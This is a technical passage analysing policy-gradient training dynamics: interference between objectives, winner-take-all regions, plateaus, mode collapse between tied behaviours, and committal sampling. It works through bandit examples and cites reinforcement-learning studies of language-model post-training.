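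The same geometry applies to other degrees of interference. If the two gradients have a constant negative cosine ρ and their lengths depend on performance in the same way as here, the chance that only one objective improves is (4/π) arctan|ρ|. This is 13 percent at a cosine of −0.1 and 99 percent at −0.98. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) construct a case of strong interference, like the second of these. Two prompts have nearly identical features but opposite correct answers, and the policy has no parameters specific to either prompt. The policy solves the easy prompt 86 percent of the time and the hard one 10 percent of the time. An ordinary policy gradient step on the two success rates would raise the first and lower the second, and only policies with almost equal values of u_1 and u_2 would improve on both.

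Changing the weights moves the strips but doesn't remove them. Suppose context 1 has twice the weight of context 2. Near the corner, both objectives then rise if J_2 is between J_1 and 4J_1, whereas with equal weights it had to be between half of J_1 and 2J_1. At (0.05, 0.15), J_1 would therefore rise instead of falling. However, J_2 falls wherever J_1 is ahead, and the chance that a random direction leads into a winner-take-all region rises to 66 percent. Unequal weights help only if the developer knows which objective will start out behind.

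### The four corners

At each corner of the square, u_1 and u_2 are both zero, so both rates are zero and the flow stops. We cannot determine how the flow behaves nearby in the usual way, from the signs of the eigenvalues of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of the rates with respect to J_1 and J_2). Every term in the rates is a product of two factors that vanish at the corners, so every entry of the Jacobian is zero there.

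Schaul and colleagues classify the corners with a different matrix, half the Jacobian of the factors 2u_1 − u_2 and 2u_2 − u_1. It gives the right type for each corner, although the determinants they print as 5/4 and −5/4 should be 3/4 and −3/4. Following the flow along the edges of the square is a more direct way to classify the corners.

At the corner (0, 1), the policy always succeeds in context 2 and always fails in context 1. On the left edge, J_1 is zero, so u_1 is zero and J_1 stays at zero. J_2 rises at the rate 2J_2²(1 − J_2)², which moves the policy towards the corner. On the top edge, J_2 stays at 1 while J_1 rises at the rate 2J_1²(1 − J_1)², which moves the policy away from the corner. The corner is therefore a saddle, a fixed point that attracts in one direction and repels in another. By symmetry, the corner (1, 0) is also a saddle.

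The corner (0, 0) is unstable because the flow leaves it along both edges. The flow arrives at (1, 1) along both edges. Inside the square, J_1 + J_2 always rises, and it reaches its maximum of 2 only at (1, 1), so that corner is stable.

A softmax policy with finite parameters never sits exactly on an edge. It follows the left edge upwards at a small distance, bends near the saddle and continues along the top. Close to (0, 1), the condition 2u_1 = u_2 becomes 2J_1 = 1 − J_2, so J_1 stops falling and starts to rise when context 2's remaining error rate is twice J_1. This matches the path from (0.05, 0.15), where J_1 reached its minimum of 0.007 when J_2 was 0.013 short of 1. Both rates are tiny there, so total reward plateaus.

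### Removing the shared bias

Without θ_3, the policy has a separate parameter for each context, which makes it tabular. The gradients become (u_1, 0) and (0, u_2), their inner product is zero, and the rates are

dJ_1/dt = u_1²
dJ_2/dt = u_2².

Neither can be negative, so the winner-take-all regions disappear. At (0.05, 0.15), J_1 now rises at 0.0023 instead of falling. The change doesn't limit what the policy can achieve, because θ_1 and θ_2 can already produce every combination of J_1 and J_2.

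The saddles remain, since the flow along the edges keeps its direction. J_2 still rises about seven times as fast as J_1 at that starting point. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the same imbalance among 100 independent contexts with ten actions each. Compared with supervised learning, the policy gradient multiplies each context's contribution by the current probability of the correct action, so contexts that the policy already handles well make up most of the update. Independence therefore stops one objective from lowering another, but it doesn't make them learn at the same speed.

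Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, measured the difference on a larger bandit, with five contexts and five actions. Each context had its own correct action, which was rewarded with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2. With a shared bias, the last context to be learned took about 400 times as many steps as the first, compared with about twice as many when each context had a separate network. These are averages over sampled runs with Adam, so the effect of the bias doesn't depend on exact gradients or infinitely small steps.

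The regions where only one objective improves also depend on the training signal. If the bias stays but the policy learns by supervised learning, which raises the log-probability of the correct action in each context, the cosine between the gradients is still −1/2. Schaul and colleagues find that J_1 then changes at the rate u_1(1 − 2J_1 + J_2), which is negative only if J_1 is more than halfway from J_2 to 1, so an objective that is behind never falls. A negative cosine thus allows winner-take-all regions, but whether the weaker objective loses depends on how each gradient's length varies with performance.

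Experimenters can't remove a language model's shared parameters, but they can vary how closely two problems are related. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on one easy and one hard mathematics problem and plotted the two success rates against each other, as on the map. They tried two easy problems that the model initially solved about equally often. One was similar to the hard problem, as measured by their text embeddings, and the other was not. With the unrelated problem, the path moved quickly along the easy axis while success on the hard problem stagnated. This stagnation was less severe with the related problem.

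Qu and colleagues attribute the stagnation to ray interference. A path along the axis is weak evidence for this, because a hard problem would start slowly even in a tabular policy. The model also learned the hard problem much faster when it trained on that problem alone, which is stronger evidence because we would not expect it from a tabular policy. However, they did not measure the gradients, and a success rate that stays near zero has little room to fall, so the experiment supports interference between the two problems but does not show that the run was in a winner-take-all region.

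### More than two objectives

With K objectives, the map becomes a K-dimensional cube. Schaul and colleagues argue that if every pair of objectives interferes negatively at every policy, winner-take-all regions must still exist near the boundaries of the cube. They do not work out the shapes of these regions.

One case is simple enough to calculate. Take K contexts and K actions, with a different correct action in each context, and suppose that within each context all the wrong actions are equally likely. The cosine between any two gradients is then −1/(2(K − 1)), so each pair interferes less as K grows, but there are also more pairs. The two effects balance, and J_k falls when

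u_k < half the average of the other objectives' u.

Suppose three objectives, A, B and C, have values 0.30, 0.02 and 0.10, so their values of u are 0.21, 0.0196 and 0.09. B falls because its u is below half the average of the other two, which is 0.075. C rises because its u is above the corresponding threshold of 0.057. A rises fastest. Since two objectives improve, this is not a winner-take-all region by the definition, even though B falls just as J_1 did in the left strip.

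The gap between the definition and the harm grows quickly with the number of objectives. The table covers the case where total performance is low and every way of splitting it among the objectives is equally likely.

| Number of objectives | Chance of starting in a winner-take-all region | Chance that at least one objective falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 24% | 84% |
| 5 | 2% | 96% |
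| 8 | 0.02% | 99.5% |

With eight objectives, it is almost impossible to start in a winner-take-all region or at a point where every objective improves. This fits the simulations of Schaul and colleagues, in which runs with eight contexts typically learned a few of them before the first plateau, at a total reward of about 3 out of 8. That suggests the runs had not started in a winner-take-all region. Most runs then learned the remaining contexts one at a time.

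In the three-objective example, what happens to C while A is being learned affects B later. C may be learned alongside A, be partly learned, or be pushed down like B. If C is not fully learned by the time A is, C and B then compete much as two objectives do on the square, with B weaker than it was at the start of training. Schaul and colleagues could not say in general how far C gets, and relied on simulations.

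No one can draw the map when every training problem is a separate objective, but the sign of each objective's rate is still well defined. Barakat and colleagues call a prompt's rate its agreement score when the step follows the gradient of average accuracy. The score is the average of the prompt's row in the Gram matrix, and it is negative when the step lowers accuracy on that prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues borrow the term "winner-take-all" for their mathematics runs but use it more loosely, because many problems in those runs improve together while others get worse. This looser sense is closer to what happens to B in the three-objective example than to the formal definition. It is also more useful for real training, where an objective can get worse even though most of the others improve.

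## How long the losing objective waits

In the two-context bandit, the losing objective always improves eventually, because the dominant objective's gradient shrinks once the policy has nearly maximized it. By then, the losing objective has usually fallen below its starting level. Coupling slows its recovery, which takes longer the further it has fallen.

### The wait after the winner is learned

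Suppose J_1 is the loser. When J_2 is close to 1, u_2 is close to zero, and the rate of J_1, which is u_1(2u_1 − u_2), reduces to

dJ_1/dt ≈ 2u_1² ≈ 2J_1²

while J_1 is small. This means that 1/J_1 falls at a constant rate of 2, so J_1 needs about 1/(2J_1) time units to take off. That is 50 units from 0.01 and 500 from 0.001. Half of the wait passes before J_1 has even doubled, which is why the learning curve looks flat and then rises suddenly.

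This estimate treats the winner's gradient as zero, but a little of it remains. Near the corner (0, 1), let e be context 2's remaining error rate. The two rates are then

dJ_1/dt ≈ J_1(2J_1 − e)
de/dt ≈ −e(2e − J_1).

J_1 is at its lowest when e = 2J_1. Solving the equations from that point gives a wait of 5/(6J_1). This is two thirds longer than the simple estimate because context 2 keeps pushing the shared bias in its own direction while it finishes learning.

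On the path from (0.05, 0.15), J_2 reaches 0.9 after about 12 time units. J_1 falls to a minimum of 0.0065 after about 55 and doesn't reach one half until about 190. If the policy had trained on context 1 alone, J_1 would have reached one half in 12. If both objectives had started at 0.1, which is the same total, both would have reached one half in 13.

### Plateaus and their flatness

Schaul and colleagues define a plateau by the shape of the learning curve. With J as the total reward, a policy is on an ε-plateau if

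0 ≤ dJ/dt ≤ ε, d²J/dt² = 0 and d³J/dt³ > 0.

In words, learning has slowed to its lowest rate and is about to speed up. A smaller ε means a flatter plateau.

In the bandit, the second derivative is zero along the line J_1 + J_2 = 1, which joins the two saddles. On this line u_1 and u_2 are equal, so the total rises at the rate

ε = 2J_1²(1 − J_1)².

A crossing counts as a plateau only if J_1 is below 0.37 or above 0.63. A balanced path crosses at (0.5, 0.5), where ε is 0.125 and learning is fastest. The path from (0.05, 0.15) crosses at J_1 ≈ 0.0077, where ε is about 0.00012.

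Schaul and colleagues give a general bound under which the delay grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. In the bandit, it grows only as 1/√ε, because near a saddle ε is about 2J_1² and the delay is proportional to 1/J_1. A plateau a hundred times flatter therefore lasts ten times as long.

The basin of attraction of a plateau is the set of starting policies whose paths lead to it. Its exact shape is hard to derive, but the winner-take-all regions give part of it. A path in the left strip can leave only when context 2 is nearly learned. If it leaves at J_1 = a and J_2 = b, it crosses the line between the saddles where J_1 is at most (1 + a − b)/2, because J_2 is still rising at least as fast as J_1. Any other path that starts in the strip with J_1 at or below a reaches a plateau at least as flat.

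The basins extend beyond the strips, but some paths that enter a strip are not affected much. On the path from (0.10, 0.15), J_1 falls only to about 0.08, and ε is roughly 0.02 when the path crosses the line. Doubling the weaker objective's starting value therefore makes the plateau more than a hundred times less flat.

### The 2019 simulations

Schaul and colleagues measured how often training plateaus. Their standard runs had two contexts and two actions, a starting total of 0.2, a step size of 0.1 and one sampled action per context in each update. A run ended when the total reached 1.9 or after 100,000 samples. For each run they recorded the slowest progress, ignoring the beginning and the final approach to the optimum.

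A fifth of the on-policy runs crossed a plateau with ε of 10⁻⁵ or less. By the formulas above, that ε corresponds to a J_1 of about 0.002 at the crossing and a delay of roughly 600 time units. These runs used no baseline, so a context contributed to an update only when its sampled action was correct. At a J_1 of 0.002, that happens about once in 500 updates.

With exact rather than sampled gradients, a path that crossed a plateau with ε near 10⁻⁴ took about ten times as many steps as a balanced one. Half of the paths that started at a total of 0.2 met a plateau at least that flat. This agrees with the worked example, in which the start at (0.05, 0.15) leads to a plateau almost that flat. If every split of 0.2 is equally likely, half of them are more uneven than this one-to-three split.

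The risk was higher when the starting total was lower or more unevenly split. Deeper and wider networks did not change the dynamics qualitatively. Adding actions that were wrong in every context made the problem easier, since learning to avoid such an action in one context helps in all of them.

### Why a flat plateau takes both interference and coupling

Schaul and colleagues generalise the bandit to any objectives whose gradients have the form

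∇J_k = f_k(J_k) · v_k,

where v_k is a direction in parameter space and f_k is a positive number that depends only on current performance. This factor falls to zero at the maximum, where nothing is left to learn.

 

For the on-policy bandit, f(J) = J(1 − J), whereas for a supervised learner, f(J) = 1 − J. The extra factor of J is the coupling, which arises because the policy learns from a correct action only as often as it produces one. At a success rate of J = 0.01, f(J) is 0.0099 for the on-policy bandit and 0.99 for the supervised learner.

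The condition for a saddle is f(0) = 0 for at least one objective. If that objective is at zero and all the others are at their maxima, every gradient vanishes and learning stops. The same condition produces a plateau nearby. If the directions v_k change little, then

d²J/dt² ≈ 2(f_1′/f_1)(dJ_1/dt)² + 2(f_2′/f_2)(dJ_2/dt)².

The total slows down as the winner finishes, because the winner's factor is falling and the second term is negative. It then speeds up as the loser starts to move, since the loser's factor is rising from zero and the first term is positive. The supervised factor only falls, so the supervised objective never speeds up and has no plateau.

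Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, also changes the factor, which becomes √(J(1 − J)) with large groups. This is still zero at J = 0 but rises much more steeply. The table gives the time J_1 needs to reach one half once context 2 is fully learned. Time units differ between methods, so times are comparable only within a column.

| Starting J_1 | On-policy gradient | GRPO, large groups | Supervised |
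|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 100 | 5.1 |

Starting ten times lower makes the on-policy wait about ten times longer and the GRPO wait about three times longer, but adds only a little over one unit of time to the supervised wait. In practice, GRPO shortens the wait less than this suggests because real groups are small. When success is much rarer than one per group, the factor for GRPO is again proportional to J, and with groups of eight the wait is only about 2.6 times shorter than the on-policy wait.

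Schaul and colleagues tested the two ingredients, interference and coupling, by removing each in turn. They removed the interference with separate networks or a tabular policy, and the coupling with supervised targets or uniformly random actions. Each change eliminated the frequent, very flat plateaus. Random actions work because the expected update is then the supervised one divided by the number of actions. Reweighting the samples to match the current policy would bring the factor J back.

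Without the shared bias, J_1 would go from 0.05 to 0.5 in 25 time units instead of 190. But the coupling would remain, and a tabular policy that started at 0.001 would still need about 1,000 time units. Interference matters mainly because it drives objectives down to levels where the coupling is severe.

### Eight objectives

In the runs with eight contexts, each plateau lasted far longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues plotted these learning curves on a logarithmic time axis. They describe the growth in plateau length as exponential and offer two explanations for it.

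One possibility is that the last objectives to be learned have declined in every earlier stage, so they start their own stage from a very low level. The reciprocal law makes this plausible. If each stage cut a waiting objective to a tenth of its previous level, each wait would be ten times as long as the last.

The other effect is interference from what the policy has already learned. A step that improves the last objective also slightly worsens the others, and their gradients then undo part of the step. Only changes that don't affect the learned objectives last, and finding them takes time, especially when updates are noisy. The two-context bandit has a mild version of this effect, which lengthens the wait from 1/(2J_1) to 5/(6J_1). The effect could be stronger with seven learned objectives, but Schaul and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

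### Stepwise learning from other causes

Plateaus followed by sudden progress also occur in supervised learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear in between. They split the relation between inputs and targets into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength s. In a network with one hidden layer, the learned strength a of a mode follows

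τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. A mode that starts at a = 10⁻⁶ reaches half its final strength after 1.9τ if s is 4, and after 6.9τ if s is 1. The error therefore drops in steps, strongest mode first.

The equation holds when the starting weights keep the modes orthogonal, so that they do not affect each other. The steps then come entirely from the modes' different speeds. The modes do compete when training starts from small random weights, but the equation still predicted the simulated curves reasonably well.

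The wait in these networks depends only logarithmically on the starting level, as in the supervised bandit. But in the limit of infinitely many layers, Saxe and colleagues find that growth is proportional to a²(s − a), which makes the wait inversely proportional to the starting level. This kind of wait is therefore not unique to reinforcement learning. Schaul and colleagues note the resemblance between the two settings but are unsure whether learning one mode ever undoes progress on another.

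Training on a single objective can also stall under a policy gradient. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that softmax policy gradient can be exponentially slow when it starts close to a policy that nearly always picks a mediocre action. That action gets a large push because its probability is high, as with the common wrong answers in the earlier examples, and the best action can even lose probability at first. A plateau in total reward is therefore weak evidence that objectives are interfering with each other.

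Gradient starvation is a different way that learning one thing can hinder learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones in classifiers. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the network's final response to j. It proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a linearised network trained with cross-entropy loss.

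This happens because both features help to classify the same examples. Once the network gets an example right using the easy feature, that example contributes almost no gradient, so the network can learn little about the other feature from it. In one experiment, networks learned to classify handwritten digits as low or high, and colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images but only 10 percent of test images. A normally trained network scored 23.7 percent on the test, while one trained on greyscale images scored 73.0 percent. Adding a penalty on the size of the network's outputs raised the score from 23.7 to 68.4 percent, so the coloured training images did contain usable information about shape.

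In the bandit, by contrast, learning the winning objective makes the losing one easier to learn, because each context has its own reward. Starvation more closely resembles the case where two behaviours earn the same reward. Once one of them earns it reliably, the advantages shrink and there is little pressure to learn the other.

### Tests in deep reinforcement learning and language models

Few studies have tested ray interference directly. The most extensive test in deep reinforcement learning is by Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. They trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge until it stalled at a score of 6,600. They then started a second agent, with its own network, from the position where the first had stalled, and it reached scores of up to 14,500. The original agent stayed at its plateau even with longer training or a larger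 network.

Across the whole set of Atari games, the second agent improved the median score by 25 percent with one learning algorithm and 17 percent with another. Fedus and colleagues also measured prediction errors directly. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on one part of the game increased errors in the other parts, whereas in Pong it mostly reduced them.

This is good evidence that interference causes plateaus, but weaker evidence about coupling. The agents learned action values from stored experience rather than following a policy gradient. The second agent also spent all its time beyond the plateau. The first had some experience there, but much less, and this difference could explain part of the gain.

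Qu and colleagues ran the closest test on language models. Besides the experiment with two problems, they trained on 256 hard problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. They then added easy problems to the training set.

| Training set | Hard problems solved in one attempt | Hard problems solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
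| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |

Progress on the hard problems levelled off when training included easy ones, but continued when the model trained on hard problems alone. Interference would produce this plateau, but so might the smaller share of hard problems in the training data. Increasing the number of easy problems from 256 to 1,000 hardly changed the share of hard problems solved within 16 attempts, which suggests that the extra easy problems mainly kept the model from learning to solve reliably what it already solved occasionally.

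When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, reward often stayed at zero until the model happened to succeed once, and then rose quickly. Coupling alone can explain both the delay and the quick rise.

An earlier version of this work, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, tracked the share of training problems that a model failed in all 16 attempts. The share fell at first and then rose, and after about 150 steps the model was failing some problems that it could solve before training. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that the number of test problems solved within 256 attempts kept falling until training ended. Neither run shows the late recovery that the bandit model predicts. The runs may have been too short, or the correct answers may have become too rare to sample.

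Such stalls may also have other causes. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, find that many hard problems remain unlearned even when the model samples correct answers. The gradients of these problems have little similarity to those of other problems, which suggests that they stall more because training on other problems doesn't help them than because it interferes.

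Later stages of learning can also depend on earlier ones. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model to rewrite strings of symbols and found that it first strengthened the basic steps and then combined them into shortcuts. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a mixture of problems in which easy ones prepare the policy for harder ones. When difficulty increases gradually, each level becomes learnable before the previous one stops providing a gradient, so training does not stall. Large gaps in difficulty produce long delays and abrupt transitions, much like those in the bandit, although here the easier problems help the policy learn the harder ones.

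## Predicting from the starting policy which objective wins

The starting policy's influence depends on the total rewards of the competing behaviours. If one policy can satisfy every objective, the starting policy affects only the order in which the objectives are learned and how long that takes. If two behaviours earn the same total, the starting policy can determine which one survives. If one behaviour earns more than the others, a behaviour that was more likely at the start can still be the most common for most of a training run.

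### When one policy satisfies every objective

The convergence proof of Mei and colleagues covers problems with many states as well as single prompts. It assumes exact gradients, a separate logit for every action in every state, and a positive probability of starting in each state. The last assumption is needed because a prompt that never appears in training contributes nothing to the gradient. Under these conditions the policy approaches the highest possible total reward, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If a single policy can maximize all the objectives, then each objective approaches its maximum regardless of the starting policy.

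If two contexts have separate parameters and low starting success rates, the objective with the larger product of weight and starting success rate takes off first. With weights w_1 and w_2 and starting success rates J_1 and J_2, each objective grows at a rate of about w_k J_k², so it takes off after about 1/(w_k J_k) time units.

This rule still holds with the shared bias in the two-context bandit. With weights, the gap between the two log-odds grows at the rate 3(w_1u_1 − w_2u_2), and u_k is close to J_k when J_k is near zero. Starting from (0.05, 0.15), the policy still learns context 2 first if context 1 has double weight, because 2 × 0.05 is less than 0.15. Context 1 would need roughly three times the weight of context 2 to be learned first.

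In GRPO, when each prompt has one correctness reward, the reward's weight cancels, but the prompt's frequency n_k still matters. With large groups, the time to take off is about 2/(n_k√J_k). Suppose prompt A has a success rate of 0.01 and appears three times as often as prompt B, which has a success rate of 0.04. The plain gradient learns B first, because 3 × 0.01 is less than 0.04, but GRPO learns A first, because 3 × √0.01 = 0.3 is more than √0.04 = 0.2.

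These rules don't account for sampling noise or for any benefit that training on one prompt has for another. They also don't cover tasks with many steps, where the delay can be far longer. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems on which the exact softmax gradient takes exponential time or longer to make even moderate progress, because the probability of the best action comes close to zero during training.

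### When two behaviours earn the same total

Suppose a prompt has two good kinds of answer. Behaviour A is a detailed answer, which earns the reward for detail but not the one for brevity, so its rewards are (1, 0). Behaviour B is a short answer, which earns (0, 1). Any other answer is a failure and earns nothing. With equal weights, A, B and any mixture of the two earn a total of 1, but the mixture determines how well the policy does on each objective.

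With exact gradients and a separate logit for each option, logit i changes at the rate π_i(s_i − s̄). The log-ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

d/dt log(π_1/π_2) = π_1(s_1 − s̄) − π_2(s_2 − s̄).

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, state this equation for any two outcomes. If the two have the same score, they have the same advantage A = s − s̄, and the equation becomes

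d/dt log(π_1/π_2) = (π_1 − π_2) · A.

When two options are tied for best, A is positive as long as any inferior option has some probability, so the likelier one's lead over the other keeps growing. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, and the alignment research group Geodesic later gave a shorter proof. In the shorter proof, the log-ratio of the likelier option's probability to the other's starts above zero and rises whenever it is above zero, so it never falls.

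The longer proof tells us more about where training ends. It replaces each logit with v_i = exp(−l_i), which changes at the rate −(s_i − s̄)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(l_j) over all the options. Two tied options have the same rate, so v_2 − v_1 stays constant. The ratio of their probabilities is

π_1/π_2 = v_2/v_1 = 1 + (v_2 − v_1)/v_1,

which rises as v_1 shrinks.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the trailing option dies out completely. In this setting it does. The logit changes always sum to zero, so the product of all the v_i is constant. Inferior options die out and their v_i grow without limit, so v_1 must shrink to zero. But v_2 always exceeds v_1 by the same amount, so it can't also shrink to zero, and the ratio v_2/v_1 grows without limit.

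This growth is slow once failures are rare. Suppose there is a single inferior option and the leader has almost all the remaining probability, and let f be the probability of failure. The leader's logit rises at a rate of about f, and the logit for failure falls at about the same rate. So log f falls at about 2f, which gives f ≈ 1/(2t). The advantage of the two good behaviours is also f, so the log-ratio grows at about 1/(2t). Integrating gives ½ log t, so the ratio grows as √t.

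The table follows the exact flow from starting probabilities of 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.50 for failure.

| Time | A | B | Failure | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.006 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 53 |

Only B earns the brevity reward, so B's column also gives the value of the brevity objective. Brevity rises from 0.20 to about 0.28 while both behaviours gain probability from failure. Once failure has little probability left, A gains probability from B and brevity falls. Total reward rises throughout, so it does not show this decline.

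The ratio grows as the square root of time only when there is one way to fail. With m ways to fail, it grows as t^(m/(m + 1)), which is almost proportional to t when m is large. GRPO also speeds up the growth. With large groups and one way to fail, its division by the standard deviation turns the advantage f into about √f, and the same calculation then gives a ratio proportional to t.

Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential and independent of the optimisation algorithm. It would be exponential only if the advantages stayed roughly constant, but they shrink as failures disappear. The claim that it is independent of the algorithm is also too strong, because some update rules leave tied options unchanged.

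### How the update rule changes the outcome

An exponential tilt multiplies the probabilities of two tied options by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. In the example, A and B would end at 0.6 and 0.4, and neither objective would ever fall. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the natural gradient has the same property.

A penalty on the distance from the starting policy also preserves the ratio in the end. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy π_0, the best policy is a tilt of π_0, proportional to

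π_0(y) · exp(s(y)/β),

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Tied options therefore return to their starting ratio even if plain gradient steps move them away from it for a while. This assumes that training gets close to the optimum of the penalised objective. With a small β and a short run, it may not.

To predict whether the objective that leads at the start will dominate, a developer has to know the update rule. For language models trained with AdamW, theory gives no firm answer.

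The developer also has to decide what counts as one option. Suppose behaviour A's total probability of 0.30 is split evenly among thirty phrasings, at 0.01 each, while B is a single output with a probability of 0.20. If every output had its own logit, each phrasing of A would get an update proportional to 0.01, and B would get one proportional to 0.20. B would win even though the policy starts out producing A more often.

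A language model's shared parameters probably prevent this. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* measures the inner products between the gradients of a seven-billion-parameter model's correct solutions to mathematics problems. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on each other. It is therefore reasonable to apply the tied-options result to methods, where a method's starting probability is the total probability of all its phrasings. But these groups of solutions are approximate, and their boundaries can move as training changes the gradients.

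### When one behaviour earns more than the others

Now suppose the policy can also give a compromise answer, C, which earns (0.6, 0.6). C is the best behaviour because it has the highest total, 1.2, but the starting policy rarely produces it. The starting probabilities are 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.01 for C and 0.49 for failure.

The average score is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.012 = 0.512. The logits start to change at the following rates:

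A: 0.30 × (1 − 0.512) = 0.146
B: 0.20 × (1 − 0.512) = 0.098
C: 0.01 × (1.2 − 0.512) = 0.007
failure: 0.49 × (0 − 0.512) = −0.251

C has the largest advantage and the smallest positive push. The next table follows the exact flow.

| Time | A | B | C | Failure | Detail objective | Brevity objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
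| 100 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 2,300 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At first both objectives rise because A and B both gain probability from failure. Brevity peaks at about 0.29 around time 6. As failure disappears, A and B compete much as they did without C, and by time 1,000 brevity has dropped well below its starting value.

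C changes the outcome when the average score passes 1, at about time 1,200, after which A and B are both below average. A loses probability faster than B because the plain gradient also multiplies a negative advantage by the current probability. C overtakes A just before time 2,400 and has almost all the probability soon afterwards. The detail objective peaks at 0.92 and ends at 0.60, while brevity recovers to 0.60.

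Anyone who stopped this run at time 1,000 would conclude that detail had won. The total is then 0.999 out of a possible 1.2, and it has hardly changed for hundreds of time units.

Under repeated exponential tilts, the ratio of C to A grows by a factor of exp(0.2) per time unit, and C catches up after 17 units. Time units differ between the two rules, so 17 is only roughly comparable with the plain gradient's nearly 2,400. But neither objective ever falls under the tilts, which shows that A's long dominance under the plain gradient comes from that gradient's extra factor of probability and not from the rewards.

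Mei and colleagues' guarantee that C eventually wins includes a bound of 1/(c²t) on the remaining error, where c is the lowest probability the best option has during training. In the example, c is about 0.0025, so the bound isn't useful until t is well over 100,000. The bound is far too pessimistic here, but it shows that c is the quantity that matters.

Their simulation shows how sensitive the delay can be to the starting probabilities. Three options have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst one starts with a probability of 0.94. If the best option starts at 0.05 and the second best at 0.01, the policy is close to optimal within 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy takes more than 7,000 steps to leave the second-best option. If all options start equally likely, the best option's probability never falls.

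A penalty on the distance from the starting policy can make the early leader's advantage permanent even when the totals differ. With β = 0.1, the best policy in the example has probabilities of about 0.52 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.13 for C. C's higher score multiplies its odds against A by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7, which is too little to overcome a 30-to-1 deficit. With β = 0.04, the factor is about 148 and C's probability rises to 0.75. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that for any fixed β, a large enough gap in reward puts nearly all the probability on one option, so the penalty determines how large the gap must be to overturn the starting policy.

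### How early luck can commit a run

So far the gradients have been exact, but real updates estimate them from samples. Sampling can create its own feedback loop. If an option happens to be sampled and the update makes it more likely, it will tend to be sampled again.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. They studied a policy with two options, worth 1 and 0, and trained it with sampled natural gradient steps and a baseline of −1. This baseline gives even the worthless option an effective reward of +1 whenever the policy samples it. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that converged to the worthless option rose with step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 percent.

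The natural gradient divides the update to a sampled option by its probability, so the update never falls below a fixed size. A run of unlucky draws can then shrink the other option's probability exponentially fast. When this happens, the chances of sampling that option on later steps add up to a finite number, and Chung and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, it is never sampled again.

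Under the plain gradient, the update to a sampled option is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the option's probability, so it shrinks as π approaches 1. *Small steps no more* (2025) uses this to prove that sampled softmax policy gradient converges to the best option with probability one, at any constant learning rate. Even if the policy drew the same option at every step t, the total probability of the others would fall no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so another option is certain to appear again. The proof assumes that no two options have the same average reward.

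*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency with a committal rate. This is the largest power α for which 1 − π would shrink at least as fast as t^(−α) if the policy sampled the same option at every step from now on, where π is the probability of that option. A higher rate means the algorithm locks in faster. The rate is at most 1 for the plain gradient, whereas 1 − π shrinks exponentially in the example of Chung and colleagues. Subtracting the policy's average reward as a baseline can restore convergence for the sampled natural gradient.

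The plain gradient favours the more common of two tied options, but the policy can always shift back towards the other. The natural gradient doesn't have this bias on average, but in a sampled run, chance can make the policy settle permanently on one option.

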